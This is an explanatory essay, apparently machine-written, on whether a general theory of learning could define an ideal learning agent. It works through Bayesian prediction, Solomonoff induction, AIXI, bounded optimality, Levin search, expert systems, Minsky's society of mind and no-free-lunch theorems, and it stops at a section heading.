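# Could a general theory of learning produce an ideal learning agent, and would that agent be a superintelligence?

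## What the question asks and the concepts it needs

Machine learning is the part of computer science in which people write a procedure that improves with data, instead of spelling out the behaviour they want step by step. The best-known AI systems of the 2020s use deep learning, a family of such procedures that adjust the millions or billions of numbers inside a neural network until the network's outputs fit the data. Doing this well is still largely a craft, in which people try changes and keep the ones that improve the results. Techniques kept for that reason, and not because they were derived from a theory, are called heuristic methods. Even Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), fourteen theorists with an interest in promoting theory, concede in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that it plays little part in the field's daily practice.

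Since the 1960s, some researchers have looked for a general theory of what the best possible learner is. One question is whether a theory could specify an ideal learning agent, meaning a system that learns from experience, and acts on what it has learned, as well as any system could. Another is whether such a theory would matter if trial and error remained the best way to build a working machine.

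A general theory of learning might produce an ideal learning agent. Engineers built steam engines before thermodynamics existed, and thermodynamics never gave them a detailed design, but it did establish the largest share of heat that any engine working between two temperatures can turn into work. Simon and colleagues find this history encouraging because the science that grew out of engines went on to explain far more than engines. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) draw a less encouraging comparison in *From AGI to ASI*. They think mathematicians understand the ideal agent well, but that nobody has derived a practical algorithm that scales from it, perhaps just as nobody can derive the design of a combustion engine from the laws of thermodynamics.

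### Ideal, bounded and explanatory theories

People who argue about a "theory of learning" often mean different things by the term, and some of their disagreement goes away once they define it.

An ideal theory defines the best learner given unlimited computation. The main example is AIXI, an agent defined by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. It predicts the world using a method called Solomonoff induction and plans to maximize expected reward. No computer can run AIXI exactly. Genewein and colleagues, including Hutter, treat AIXI as the upper limit of machine intelligence.

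A bounded theory defines the best learner under limited time and memory. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian (1995) complained that AI had taken perfect rationality as its foundation, which no real machine can achieve, and that this had opened a gap between the field's theory and its practice. They proposed instead to look for the bounded-optimal program, which is the one that does best at a given kind of task out of all the programs a given machine can run, with time spent deliberating counted against it. They showed how to construct such agents for a simple class of machines working in real time. They also defined a looser version that allows a program a machine that is faster by some constant factor, much as computer scientists ignore constant factors when they compare algorithms.

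*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that AIXI's policy is defined to maximise expected reward without taking the agent's own computation into account. Even an environment with a short description can take a great deal of computation to predict, just as it takes a great deal to work out the best first move in chess from rules that fit on a page.

An explanatory theory predicts how existing learning systems behave, whether or not they are the best possible. Simon and colleagues want one for neural networks and propose to call it learning mechanics. It would predict how training unfolds, what representations form inside the network and how well the trained network performs. It would describe coarse averages and leave out most of the fine detail, much as the physics of gases leaves out most of the individual particles. It would also put accurate predictions of the typical case ahead of guarantees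 about the worst case.

Success with one of these would not guarantee success with the others. A perfect definition of the ideal agent might not help an engineer decide what to run on a machine with finite memory. A program that is bounded-optimal on one machine may be a poor choice on another with twice the memory. The bounded-optimal program could also turn out to be a patchwork of special-purpose tricks, in which case a bounded theory would justify heuristic methods rather than replace them. An explanatory theory could precisely predict the behaviour of a network that learns badly. Failure with one does not imply failure with the others either. For example, the proof that no computer can run AIXI is no evidence against a law that predicts the results of future training runs.

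### Learning as prediction

The simplest learner only predicts. Suppose a device prints a 0 or a 1 every second, and before each symbol appears, the learner has to give the probability of a 0 and of a 1. A hypothesis is a rule that supplies those probabilities. Suppose the learner considers two hypotheses. The alternating rule puts probability 1 on the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, and the fair-coin rule gives every symbol probability ½. Before any data arrive, the learner gives each hypothesis a weight, called its prior probability, such as 0.1 for the alternating rule and 0.9 for the fair-coin rule.

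The device prints 0101. Bayes' rule says how to change the weights. Multiply each hypothesis's prior by the probability it gave to what happened, then rescale so that the weights add up to 1:

$$P(h \mid x) = \frac{P(h)\,P(x \mid h)}{\sum_{h'} P(h')\,P(x \mid h')}$$

Here $h$ is a hypothesis and $x$ is the data. The sequence 0101 has probability 1 under the alternating rule, so the rule's product is 0.1. It has probability 1/16 under the coin hypothesis, so the coin's product is 0.05625. After rescaling, the alternating rule's weight has risen from 0.1 to 0.64, and the coin's has fallen from 0.9 to 0.36. To predict the fifth symbol, the learner averages the two forecasts by weight, so the probability of a 0 is 0.64 × 1 + 0.36 × 0.5 = 0.82.

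Most of the field scores a forecast like that one by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the learner gave to what happened, measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. If the fifth symbol is a 0, the loss is −log₂ 0.82, or about 0.29 bits. If it is a 1, the loss is −log₂ 0.18, or about 2.47 bits, and the alternating rule's weight drops to zero and stays there. The more confident a wrong forecast is, the larger the loss. A good coding scheme can store a symbol of probability p in about −log₂ p bits, so a better predictor is also a better compressor, and people in the field use the two words almost interchangeably.

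Over the first four symbols, the fair-coin rule alone would have lost 4 bits, the alternating rule none, and the learner, which mixes the two, about 2.68. A learner's regret is its loss minus that of a chosen comparison learner on the same data. Because the alternating rule has a prior weight of 0.1, the mixture gives every sequence at least 0.1 times the probability that rule gives it. The learner's regret against the alternating rule is therefore at most log₂ 10, about 3.32 bits, however long the device runs. The prior thus sets a fixed limit on the extra loss from not knowing the right rule in advance.

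That guarantee is a large part of Bayesian prediction's appeal to theorists, but it covers only rules on the learner's list. If the device prints the binary digits of pi, a learner with these two hypotheses will settle on the coin hypothesis and incur a loss of one bit per symbol forever. So a general theory of prediction has to specify which hypotheses belong on the list and how much weight each should start with.

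The data alone cannot determine how a sequence continues. The sequence 0101 fits the alternating rule, but it fits "0101 and then nothing but 1s" and infinitely many other continuations equally well. The assumptions that lead a learner to prefer some of these to others are its inductive bias. In the example, the bias is explicit in the prior. In a neural network, it comes from the architecture and the training procedure, and nobody wrote it down as a list of weights on hypotheses, but researchers can still detect it. Simon and colleagues cite experiments in which image generators with different architectures produced near-identical pictures from the same random noise, which suggests that the designs share a bias.

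### From predictor to agent

Unlike a forecaster of 0s and 1s, which has no influence on what the device prints next, a reinforcement-learning agent affects what it observes. It takes an action, and the environment, which is everything the agent interacts with, returns an observation and a number called the reward. The agent's task is to collect as much reward as it can over time. For example, for a program that plans a delivery van's route each morning, the actions are choices of road, the observations are travel times, and the reward might be the number of parcels delivered by evening.

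This is harder than prediction in several ways. The program only learns about roads it sends the van down, so it must sometimes give up a good route today to find out whether another would be better for the rest of the year. A bad evening may result from one turn at nine in the morning, and the reward alone doesn't identify the turn. The program also needs to weigh a parcel next month against a parcel today. Genewein and colleagues note that when a task has no fixed end, there is no unique right way to do this, so somebody has to choose a discounting scheme, a rule for weighing near rewards against distant ones. So even with unlimited computation, an agent is ideal only relative to a reward and a timescale that are chosen outside the theory of learning.

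### How developers build a frontier model in 2026

A frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, begins as a large network of the transformer type. In pretraining, the developer runs the network over a very large body of text and adjusts its numbers to lower its log loss on the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the training data for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as a mix of public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic data, meaning data generated by other models. Developers now usually add a midtraining stage. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) describes one at the chip company NVIDIA that ran for hundreds of billions of tokens on code repositories, commit histories and build logs, with a small share of recordings of agents at work. The developer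 next fine-tunes the model on examples of the desired behaviour, most of them synthetic. In reinforcement learning, the stage after that, the model attempts tasks and the training procedure strengthens whatever earned reward. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes using this stage to train models to write out a long chain of thought, or line of reasoning, before they answer. The developer then typically freezes the network's numbers. The model's results can still improve at run time with longer reasoning, a choice among several attempts, document search, and tools such as a code interpreter.

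Much of this is heuristic. Singhal and colleagues found that very long fine-tuning can make a model harder to improve afterwards with reinforcement learning. They also found that measurements on the midtrained model did not reliably predict its performance after the later stages, so they judged each version of their recipe by running a short, standard round of fine-tuning and checking the results. With a theory of the process, they would not need to run that test.

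Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that the assorted techniques mostly draw out abilities already created by a single, much simpler process, the training of one predictor on a very large body of data. His evidence is a set of models' log losses on OpenAI's own code. GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 per token and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the loss fell from about 1.43 to 1.10 bits per token, which looks small next to the change in what the models can do.

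But log loss doesn't capture all of a model's capability. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic that pretraining loss is an excellent research tool but takes no account of the reinforcement-learning stage. A Chinese news report on the reply, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), gives figures for four OpenAI models. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss, 0.876, but scores 137, below o1 and o3. Pachocki concedes the general point and says that chain-of-thought reasoning raises capability drastically without lowering the loss at all.

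Both can be right. Log loss is a principled target, and the theory of prediction uses it too. It defines what a developer should minimise but gives very little guidance on how, such as which architecture and data to use, how to order the data, and how much computation to use. It also doesn't determine which tasks to reward after pretraining, which is a growing part of the work. Genewein and colleagues report that over the past year midtraining and the later stages have begun to match pretraining in the amount of computation used, and in some cases exceed it.

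### What counts as a superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues define a superintelligence as a system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks and in virtually all domains of human activity. As an example of such a group, they suggest tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. The system should reliably beat them, in perhaps a tenth of the time. The technology is limited to that of 2010 because a group with no limit on its tools could build a superintelligence first and give it the problem. Millions of copies of one model working together can count as a superintelligence, but programs that are superhuman in only one domain, such as the Go player AlphaGo, don't.

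This definition is based on capability, so a system can meet it however it learns, and even if it has stopped learning. A neural network whose weights no longer change could meet it if it had learned enough in training. So could an organisation of very many fast copies of a system, each no cleverer than a person. A program derived from an ideal theory might also meet it, but being derived from that theory, or learning from less data than a rival, would not count towards meeting it.

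An ideal learner need not be capable of much before it has any experience. AIXI with no experience would lose to a basic chess app, because it would have no way of knowing the rules or that winning brings reward. Genewein and colleagues point out that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so it should be compared with an architecture together with its training procedure. A fair comparison with a finished model requires giving AIXI the same training data first. Even then, they say, a specialised system such as a large transformer may do better on a particular set of tests, and AIXI is certain to do better only when the tests are broad enough. They also accept that someone may build a practical superintelligence before anyone connects this theory with deep learning.

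## 1956 to 1986: Solomonoff's universal prediction and the case for many methods

Artificial intelligence got its name at a workshop at Dartmouth College, New Hampshire, in the summer of 1956. Two attendees, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, brought a program that proved theorems in logic. With the programmer Cliff Shaw, they later wrote the General Problem Solver, which kept its method for solving problems separate from the facts about any one problem. They hoped this separation would let a single method work on a very wide range of problems.

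A user gave the program a starting situation, a goal and a list of operators, meaning moves that turn one situation into another. The program found a difference between the situation and the goal, then looked up in a table which operators reduce that kind of difference. If it could not yet apply the operator, it set a smaller goal of reaching a situation where it could. Newell and Simon explained the idea with the example of a parent taking a child to nursery school. The difference is distance, and a car reduces distance, but the car won't start without a new battery, so the next goal is to get a battery.

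This worked on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, and George Ernst and Newell reported in 1969 that a later version had handled eleven kinds of task. But the search grew very quickly with the length of the solution. If ten operators apply in each situation, there are 100,000 sequences of five moves and 10²⁰ sequences of twenty. The program needed a good table to avoid trying most of them, and people largely had to supply that table for each new kind of problem, so the program was less general than its name suggests.

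### Every program as a hypothesis

Ray Solomonoff, a physicist by training, was also at Dartmouth that summer, where he circulated a draft of *An Inductive Inference Machine* (1956). He was interested in machines that learn from examples, and he thought they should use probability, which many AI researchers of the time did not want. Grace Solomonoff (2026), in *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability*, describes him as championing it through the decades when it was unpopular. He published his general theory of learning in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964), which treats every problem of learning from data as one of predicting how a sequence of symbols continues.

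Bayes' rule requires a list of hypotheses and their starting weights but doesn't supply either. Solomonoff's list contains every program for one fixed universal computer, which is a computer that can run any program if it has enough time and memory. Each program is a string of bits and represents the hypothesis that the data will continue as the program's output does.

A program's weight is the probability of producing it by flipping a coin for each bit. A particular 5-bit program has a weight of 2⁻⁵, or 1/32, and each further bit halves the weight. To keep the weights from adding up to more than 1, no program may be the beginning of another. Without this condition, every string of bits could be a program. The 2ⁿ programs of each length n would then have a total weight of 1, and the sum over all lengths would be infinite.

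The prior probability that a sequence begins with the string $x$ is then the total weight of all the programs whose output begins with $x$. In the notation of Legg (2008), in *Machine Super Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis that Hutter supervised, this is

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

where $U$ is the universal computer, $\ell(p)$ is the length of the program $p$, and the asterisk stands for any continuation. This is the universal prior. To predict the next symbol, take the share of that weight which belongs to programs that go on to print a 0:

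$$M(0 \mid x) = \frac{M(x0)}{M(x)}$$

Prediction by this rule is called Solomonoff induction. A program that has printed a wrong symbol is permanently dropped from the sum. All other programs stay in, however contrived, but shorter ones get more weight. Legg illustrates this with the numbers 1, 3, 5, 7. The obvious rule is that these are the odd numbers, which gives 9 next. The rule 2n − 1 + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4) fits the same four numbers but gives 33. Solomonoff induction keeps both rules but gives the second a much lower weight because it takes more bits to write down.

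Now suppose that a device has printed 01010101. Let "alternate" be a program of 5 bits, and let "fair coin" be a program of 3 bits that copies whatever random bits follow it to the output. (These lengths are made up to keep the sums easy.) Before any data, the coin program is ahead by 4 to 1, since its weight is 1/8 and the other's is 1/32. The alternating program prints the eight symbols with certainty, so it keeps all its weight, 2⁻⁵. The coin program prints those eight symbols with probability 2⁻⁸, which leaves it with 2⁻³ × 2⁻⁸ = 2⁻¹¹. The odds are now 2⁶, or 64 to 1, for alternation. If these were the only two programs, the probability that the next symbol is a 0 would be

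$$\frac{64}{65}\times 1 + \frac{1}{65}\times\frac{1}{2} \approx 0.992$$

The two programs had equal weight after two symbols, and the odds in favor of the alternating program double with every further symbol that follows the pattern. A third program, "01010101, then only 1s", also fits the data perfectly. If it takes 15 bits, its weight is 1/1,024 of the alternating program's, and including it lowers the forecast only from 0.992 to 0.991.

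Infinitely many programs cannot all have the same positive weight, because the weights must add up to 1 or less. Even for a short list of hypotheses, equal weights depend on how the hypotheses are grouped. Legg gives the example of a coin that may be biased to heads, biased to tails, or fair. Equal weights give fairness a prior of 1/3. If the two kinds of bias are merged into one hypothesis, fairness gets 1/2, though nobody has learned anything about the coin. Weights based on program length also change under simple regroupings like this, but only by a small constant factor.

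The length of the shortest program that prints a string $x$ and then stops is now called the string's Kolmogorov complexity, $K(x)$. A string of a million 1s has low complexity, and so do the first million binary digits of pi, because a short program can generate either one. Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves. There are $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits but fewer than $2^{n-10}$ programs shorter than $n-10$ bits, so fewer than one $n$-bit string in 1,024 has a program more than 10 bits shorter than itself.

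Solomonoff had the idea before the Soviet mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, who published it in 1965, and before Gregory Chaitin, who arrived at it independently in the United States. According to an obituary by Péter Gács and Paul Vitányi, *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, his publications got little attention until Kolmogorov began referring to them in 1968. Their style probably didn't help, since Solomonoff wrote that he was presenting few rigorous results and was not certain whether the first of his four models was equivalent to the other three. Kolmogorov told his student Leonid Levin to read and cite the work. *Algorithmic information theory and martingales* (2009) reports Levin's recollection that he soon gave up, frustrated by passages in which the author merely "feels" that an equation is right. Levin nevertheless put the theory on a rigorous footing around 1970.

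### How much the predictor can lose

Levin's version is closer to ordinary Bayesian prediction. Each hypothesis ν assigns a probability to every string, and K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that specifies the hypothesis. The predictor uses the mixture

$$\xi(x) = \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(x)$$

Legg notes that ξ and M always agree to within a constant factor, so the choice between them does not matter for most theoretical purposes.

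Take any hypothesis μ on the list. As with the learner that had only two rules, the mixture is at least as large as each of its terms:

$$\xi(x) \ge 2^{-K(\mu)}\mu(x)$$

So the regret against μ is at most log₂ 1/w bits, where w is the starting weight of μ, which here is K(μ) bits. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, stresses that this bound holds on every sequence, whatever produced it. In the example, the regret is at most 5 bits against the alternating program and at most 3 against the coin. Counting only those two programs, the mixture's loss over the eight symbols is about 4.98 bits, so its regret against the alternating program is already close to the 5-bit limit.

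Solomonoff wanted to know how far the predicted probabilities would be from the true ones. When the data do come from μ, the expected squared gap between the two forecasts at any step is at most half the expected extra log loss at that step, with the loss in natural logarithms. Add up the steps, and convert bits to natural logarithms by multiplying by ln 2:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\xi(0\mid x_{<t})-\mu(0\mid x_{<t})\big)^2\Big] \le \frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu)$$

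Here $x_{<t}$ is everything that came before symbol $t$. Solomonoff had this proof by 1968 but published it only in 1978.

The left-hand side covers an infinite run, and the right-hand side is a fixed number. If the true process takes 100 bits to specify, the total squared error is at most about 34.7. Each forecast that misses the true probability by more than 0.1 adds at least 0.01 to that total, so on average there can be at most about 3,470 such misses. The bound doesn't limit how late they can occur. It applies to any process whose probabilities some program can compute, even if the symbols depend on one another or the process changes over time.

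Sterkenburg argues that the theorem does not prove that simple explanations are more likely to be true. The proof needs every hypothesis to have some positive weight, and a quite different set of positive weights would also give a finite bound for each hypothesis. Program length only determines which hypotheses are easier to learn, and it depends on the choice of universal computer, a difficulty that later theorists emphasized. Sterkenburg's argument seems right, but Solomonoff's result is still remarkable because it shows that a learner can consider every computable hypothesis at once and still learn.

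### Why no computer can run it

Computing M(x) exactly requires knowing which programs ever print x. A program that printed seven correct symbols and has since run for a year without printing another might print the eighth tomorrow, or never. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually finish or run forever. This is known as the halting problem, and the same obstacle makes it impossible to compute M(x) exactly.

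A computer can still approach M(x) from below. It runs more and more programs for longer and longer, adding a program's weight to the total whenever its output reaches x. The total never falls, but nobody can tell how far below M(x) it still is. Estimates of predictions can fall as well as rise, because each is a ratio of two such totals. Sterkenburg points out that more computation may therefore make an estimate less accurate before making it more accurate. Some programs also print x and then print nothing more. Their weight counts towards M(x) but not towards either continuation, so the probabilities of a 0 and a 1 can add up to less than 1 unless they are rescaled.

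K(x) has the same problem. A computer can find shorter and shorter programs for a string but cannot, in general, prove that it has found the shortest. In an interview published by Mind Matters, *How did Ray Solomonoff Kickstart Algorithmic Information Theory?* (2021), Chaitin recalled being fascinated that most strings have no structure, yet it is almost never possible to prove that a particular string has none.

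No predictor that runs on a computer can give a similar guarantee by keeping its total loss within a fixed amount of every other such predictor's. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had shown this in 1963, in a critique of Rudolf Carnap, one of Solomonoff's teachers at Chicago. Sterkenburg gives a short form of the argument. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can build a sequence by computing the predictor's probabilities for the two possible symbols at each step and writing down one to which it gave ½ or less. The predictor loses at least one bit on every symbol. But the predictor plus a few more lines of code can generate the sequence, so another program can predict it without loss.

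This did not trouble Solomonoff, who thought his theory could serve as a "gold standard" for practical methods to approximate as well as they could. Sterkenburg doubts that it offers much guidance, because every approximation that a computer can run loses the guarantee that made the ideal attractive, and the theory does not rank approximations over the short term. The objection came up again when researchers trained neural networks as approximations.

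### Levin's universal search

In 1973 Levin published a general method that does take computing time into account. It applies to problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as factoring a large number. The method runs all programs side by side, gives each program of length n a fraction 2⁻ⁿ of the computer's time, and checks whatever each one prints. If some program of length n can produce a correct answer and have it checked in t steps, the search finds an answer within roughly 2ⁿ × t steps.

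The program's length stays the same as the problems get bigger, so Levin's search is at most a constant factor slower than the fastest program for factoring, even if nobody knows what that program is. This was an early result of the kind a bounded theory needs. Russell and Subramanian later allowed for constant factors in the same way in their looser definition of a bounded-optimal agent.

The constant can be enormous. Suppose the right program is 100 bits long, about the size of 12 characters of plain text, and solves the problem in a millionth of a second. The search could take 2¹⁰⁰ times as long, or about 40 million billion years. Levin recognized the problem. "Only math nerds would call 2⁵⁰⁰ finite," he said, according to Hutter's web page *Algorithmic Information Theory*.

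Solomonoff adopted the method for his own work. He measured how hard a solution is to find this way by its "conceptual jump size", which Grace Solomonoff describes in *A Few Notes on Multiple Theories and Conceptual Jump Size*. It is the time it takes to test a candidate, divided by the candidate's probability. A machine can reduce the jump size by solving easy problems first and keeping the useful pieces, so that the next solution is short when written in terms of those pieces. If earlier work shrinks the 100-bit program to 30 bits, the search takes about 18 minutes.

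### Knowledge instead of a general method

That arithmetic implies that what a machine already knows can matter far more than how it searches. Many AI researchers came to the same view from practice. From 1965, Edward Feigenbaum and his colleagues at Stanford worked on DENDRAL, a program that inferred the structure of a molecule from its mass spectrum, a record of the masses of its fragments. The general approach, generating every structure that fits the chemical formula and testing each against the spectrum, is impractical for larger molecules because far too many structures fit. The Stanford group asked chemists how they interpreted spectra and put the answers into the program as rules. For instance, two peaks whose masses add up to the mass of the whole molecule plus 28 suggest a ketone, because a carbon and an oxygen atom together weigh 28 and both fragments can include them. With enough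 such rules, the program never had to consider most of the structures.

In 1971 Feigenbaum, Bruce Buchanan and Joshua Lederberg argued from this experience that general problem solvers were too weak to be the basis of programs that perform well. MYCIN, another Stanford program, had several hundred rules about infections. When Victor Yu and colleagues tested it on ten cases of meningitis in 1979, outside specialists gave its choice of drugs an acceptability rating of 65%, and none of the five Stanford faculty members tested scored above 62.5%. No general method of the time came close to that score on a medical problem. But MYCIN could not handle problems outside its subject, and people had written all its rules.

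Douglas Lenat came to the same position through work on learning. His program AM, from the 1970s, started with about a hundred elementary mathematical concepts and some rules of thumb for exploring them. It rediscovered ideas such as the prime numbers but then stopped making progress, and Lenat concluded that its rules of thumb did not suit the new concepts it had reached. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987), he and Feigenbaum argued that learning happens at the edge of what one already knows, so a system that knows little learns slowly. Lenat had started the Cyc project in 1984 with the aim of writing down common-sense knowledge by hand until the system knew enough to learn the rest by reading.

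As a criticism of Solomonoff, this is only partly successful, because his theory can take prior knowledge into account. Legg notes that one can measure the length of each program given what the learner already knows, and the limit on total error then shrinks accordingly. But the theory doesn't supply that knowledge, and Lenat and Feigenbaum were surely right that supplying it is most of the problem for a machine with limited time. The plan to type it in worked less well. Cyc's staff were still adding rules by hand decades later, while the language models of the 2020s learned a great deal of common sense by training to predict text.

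### Minsky's society of mind

Marvin Minsky, who had been at Dartmouth with Solomonoff and later co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, objected to explaining intelligence by any single principle. In *The Society of Mind* (1986) he proposed that a mind consists of many small agents, none of them intelligent. In one of his examples, a child stacks blocks using an agent called Builder, which only switches on other agents that find a block, pick it up and put it down. Those in turn switch on agents for seeing, grasping and moving. Near the end of the book, Minsky attributes the power of intelligence to the variety of methods in a mind and the ways one can take over when another gets stuck, rather than to any one trick.

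Minsky explained learning in the same way. In an experiment by the psychologist Jean Piaget, an adult pours water from a short, wide jar into a tall, thin one. Children of about five tend to say that there is now more water, while children a few years older say that the amount is the same. On Minsky's account, the younger child's answer comes from an agent that judges by height. The older child has acquired a manager over the agents for height and width. When those two disagree, the manager loses its influence, and the answer comes from another agent, which has kept track that nobody added any water. The child has learned a new way to organize old abilities, and Minsky thought that many important steps in mental growth were like this.

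The book consists of about 270 short essays, mostly conjecture, with no theorems and no working program, so it is weak evidence about how minds work. It doesn't really conflict with Solomonoff's theory, which is about a predictor with unlimited computation. That predictor runs every method and weights each by its length and how well it has predicted so far, so it never has to choose among them. A brain or a computer can run only a few methods at a time, and Minsky may well be right that a good design for such a machine is a large collection of special methods with managers to switch between them.

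People who favour the ideal theory often quote Minsky in support. Hutter's page quotes him as calling algorithmic probability, the idea behind the universal prior, "the most important discovery since Gödel" and telling everybody to spend the rest of their lives working on it. Minsky was speaking on a panel called *The Limits of Understanding*, and Chaitin, who was also on the panel, confirms the gist in the Mind Matters interview. Chaitin also remembers Minsky saying that the exact prediction would take an infinite amount of computing and that people should look for good approximations. Hutter's shortened quotation omits this reservation. Chaitin adds that Minsky liked to be provocative.

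The World Science Festival (2010) listed the panel for June 4, 2010, more than five years before Minsky's death in 2016, though Chaitin places it only about a year before. It is also unclear whether Minsky's praise marked a change of mind. In a filmed interview for Web of Stories, he described people as "like committees of competing interests" and asked for more researchers to get five or ten years of funding to develop "more complicated theories" of the higher levels of thought. The two views are consistent, since a good approximation to Solomonoff's predictor might itself be made up of competing parts.

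## From 1984: what theorems rule out for a general learner

Minsky's advice to look for good approximations to Solomonoff's predictor assumes that good ones exist. In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant made computing time part of the definition of learning, and theorists have since proved many limits on what any learning program can do, or can do quickly. This section starts with the limits that hold even with unlimited computation.

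### No free lunch

In 1996 David Wolpert proved that, averaged over all possible functions a learner might face, every learning algorithm does equally well on inputs it has not yet seen. Theorists call results like this "no free lunch" theorems. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a version that can be proved by counting alone.

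Suppose the learner is looking for a function that takes a whole number from 0 to 18 and returns a number in the same range. It sees that 4 goes to 4, 8 goes to 8 and 11 goes to 11. Each of the other 16 inputs could still have any of 19 values, so 19¹⁶ functions, about 288 quintillion, fit the data. If we fix the output for input 0, 15 inputs remain free, which leaves 19¹⁵ functions, about 15 quintillion, whichever output we picked. Each possible output for 0 therefore occurs in exactly one nineteenth of the functions that fit.

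The function that returns its input fits the three observations and gives 0 at 0. The function x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), taking the remainder after division by 19, also fits them but gives 9 at 0. Most people would guess the first function, but a Bayesian learner that starts with equal weight on all functions gives both the same probability. Even after 18 observations, it would give each possible value at the last input a probability of 1/19.

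The common advice to pick the function from a small family reduces the risk of an accidental fit when there is a lot of data, but it doesn't help anyone choose between two families of the same size. The straight lines a₁x + a₀ are a family with 361 members. The functions x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀ are also a family with 361 members, and they include the odd-looking function above.

Having met many straight lines and very few of those cubics doesn't by itself give people a reason to expect another straight line. Learning from many tasks how to learn a new one is called meta-learning, and the same counting applies to it. If each of the 19¹⁹ functions has a number, a history of past tasks is a list of numbers, and guessing the next task's function means guessing the next number. If all lists are equally likely, a thousand straight lines in a row make a straight line no more likely next time. Ebtekar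 and colleagues apply this to a toy model of evolution, in which each creature is born with one of the functions and dies when it gives a wrong answer. If the first generation is a uniform sample of all functions, the creatures that survive three days of tests do no better than chance on the fourth.

The result is less alarming than it sounds, because nearly all the functions in the average are patternless, just as most strings are. Nobody believes the world is patternless, but past success alone cannot justify assuming that it has patterns, because the theorem also applies to lessons drawn from past success. So an ideal theory has to start with an inductive bias and defend it in some other way.

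### A prior built on what the learner already has

Ebtekar and colleagues ask which predictors a learner needs to compete with, rather than trying to prove that the world is simple. A program with next year's share prices written into it would beat every other forecaster, but nobody can write that program today. A learner would only need to do almost as well as every predictor that somebody could actually obtain.

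They count a predictor as accessible if a short program can produce it from information already available to the learner, which they call the learner's "information vantage point". The text of *Hamlet* is long, for instance, but a person with an internet connection can get it with a one-line command, and a person who knows the play by heart needs only the title.

Oracle Solomonoff induction is Solomonoff's predictor running on a universal computer that can also read q, which stands for everything the learner has at hand. Its prior $M^q(x)$ is the probability that a program whose bits are chosen by coin flips, with access to q, prints something that begins with x. If q contains a software library or a trained language model, a program that uses it needs only a few bits to point to it.

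Now take any rival predictor $\mu_p$ with code p, and let L be log loss. On any data x whatsoever,

$$L(M^q,x)-L(\mu_p,x)\;\le\;\log_2\frac{M^{p,q}(x)}{M^q(x)}+c$$

where $M^{p,q}$ is the same predictor with access to both q and the rival's code, and c depends only on the universal computer. The proof takes a few lines. A predictor that can read p has a very short program available, namely "run p", so it loses at most a constant number of bits more than the rival. The rest of the regret is whatever the learner would have saved by reading p. That saving measures how much information about the data the rival's code contains beyond what is in q. If the code contains none, the rival can win by only a few bits.

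The bound in Solomonoff's original theory grows with the length of the rival's code, whether or not the code is relevant. If the rival's code includes a million random bits unrelated to the data, the old bound is too large to be useful, while the new one stays small. Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that no small program can create the relevant information, even using random numbers. In the example with 19 points, it is easy to write a predictor that chooses "return the input" after one observation, but a predictor that chooses the cubic that early would need the equivalent of the other two observations built in.

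This is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorem, because on patternless data the oracle predictor does as badly as every other predictor. The guarantee is only that no realistic alternative would have done much better. It also ignores computing time, and the paper suggests that an unlimited search for good predictors could perhaps have found the transformer even in Plato's time.

Sterkenburg doubts that any prior deserves to be called universal, partly because the prior depends on the choice of computer. A universal computer could run the one-bit program "0" by printing 0101 and then only 1s, and run any program that begins with a 1 as an ordinary machine would after removing that first bit. It could still run every program, but the first sequence would have a prior weight of 1/2, while a 5-bit program for the alternating sequence would become a 6-bit one with a weight of 1/64. After 0101,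 the odds would be 32 to 1 that the next symbol is a 1.

That particular mistake does little harm, because if the next symbol is a 0, the strange program drops out and the limit on regret against the alternating program has risen by only one bit. But one can build in much longer mistakes. Defenders of the theory reply that a change of computer alters the length of the shortest program by at most a constant. Sterkenburg answers that the difference per symbol shrinks as the data grow if the two computers are fixed in advance, but that once the data are fixed, two computers can disagree about them by any amount. For every pair of such priors, there are also sequences on which their predictions never converge.

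Sterkenburg adds that any predictor a computer can run counts as a finite approximation of Solomonoff induction for some choice of universal computer. Calling a system an approximation of the ideal is therefore uninformative unless someone specifies the universal computer and justifies the choice. The only practical advice left is to include as many hypotheses as possible, and that advice hardly depends on the mathematics. Sterkenburg would rather designers studied the inductive bias their method actually has.

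Ebtekar and colleagues deal with the choice of computer by putting all known programming languages into q, so that switching to a more suitable one costs little. This seems a real improvement, since what an engineer can download is a matter of fact and not of taste. It also gives Sterkenburg a good part of the argument. A learner in 1960 and a learner in 2026 have different stocks of information and hence different priors, so the theory no longer offers a single prior that is right for everyone. (For agents, which act as well as predict, a bad prior can do more lasting damage.)

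### No short program learns everything simple

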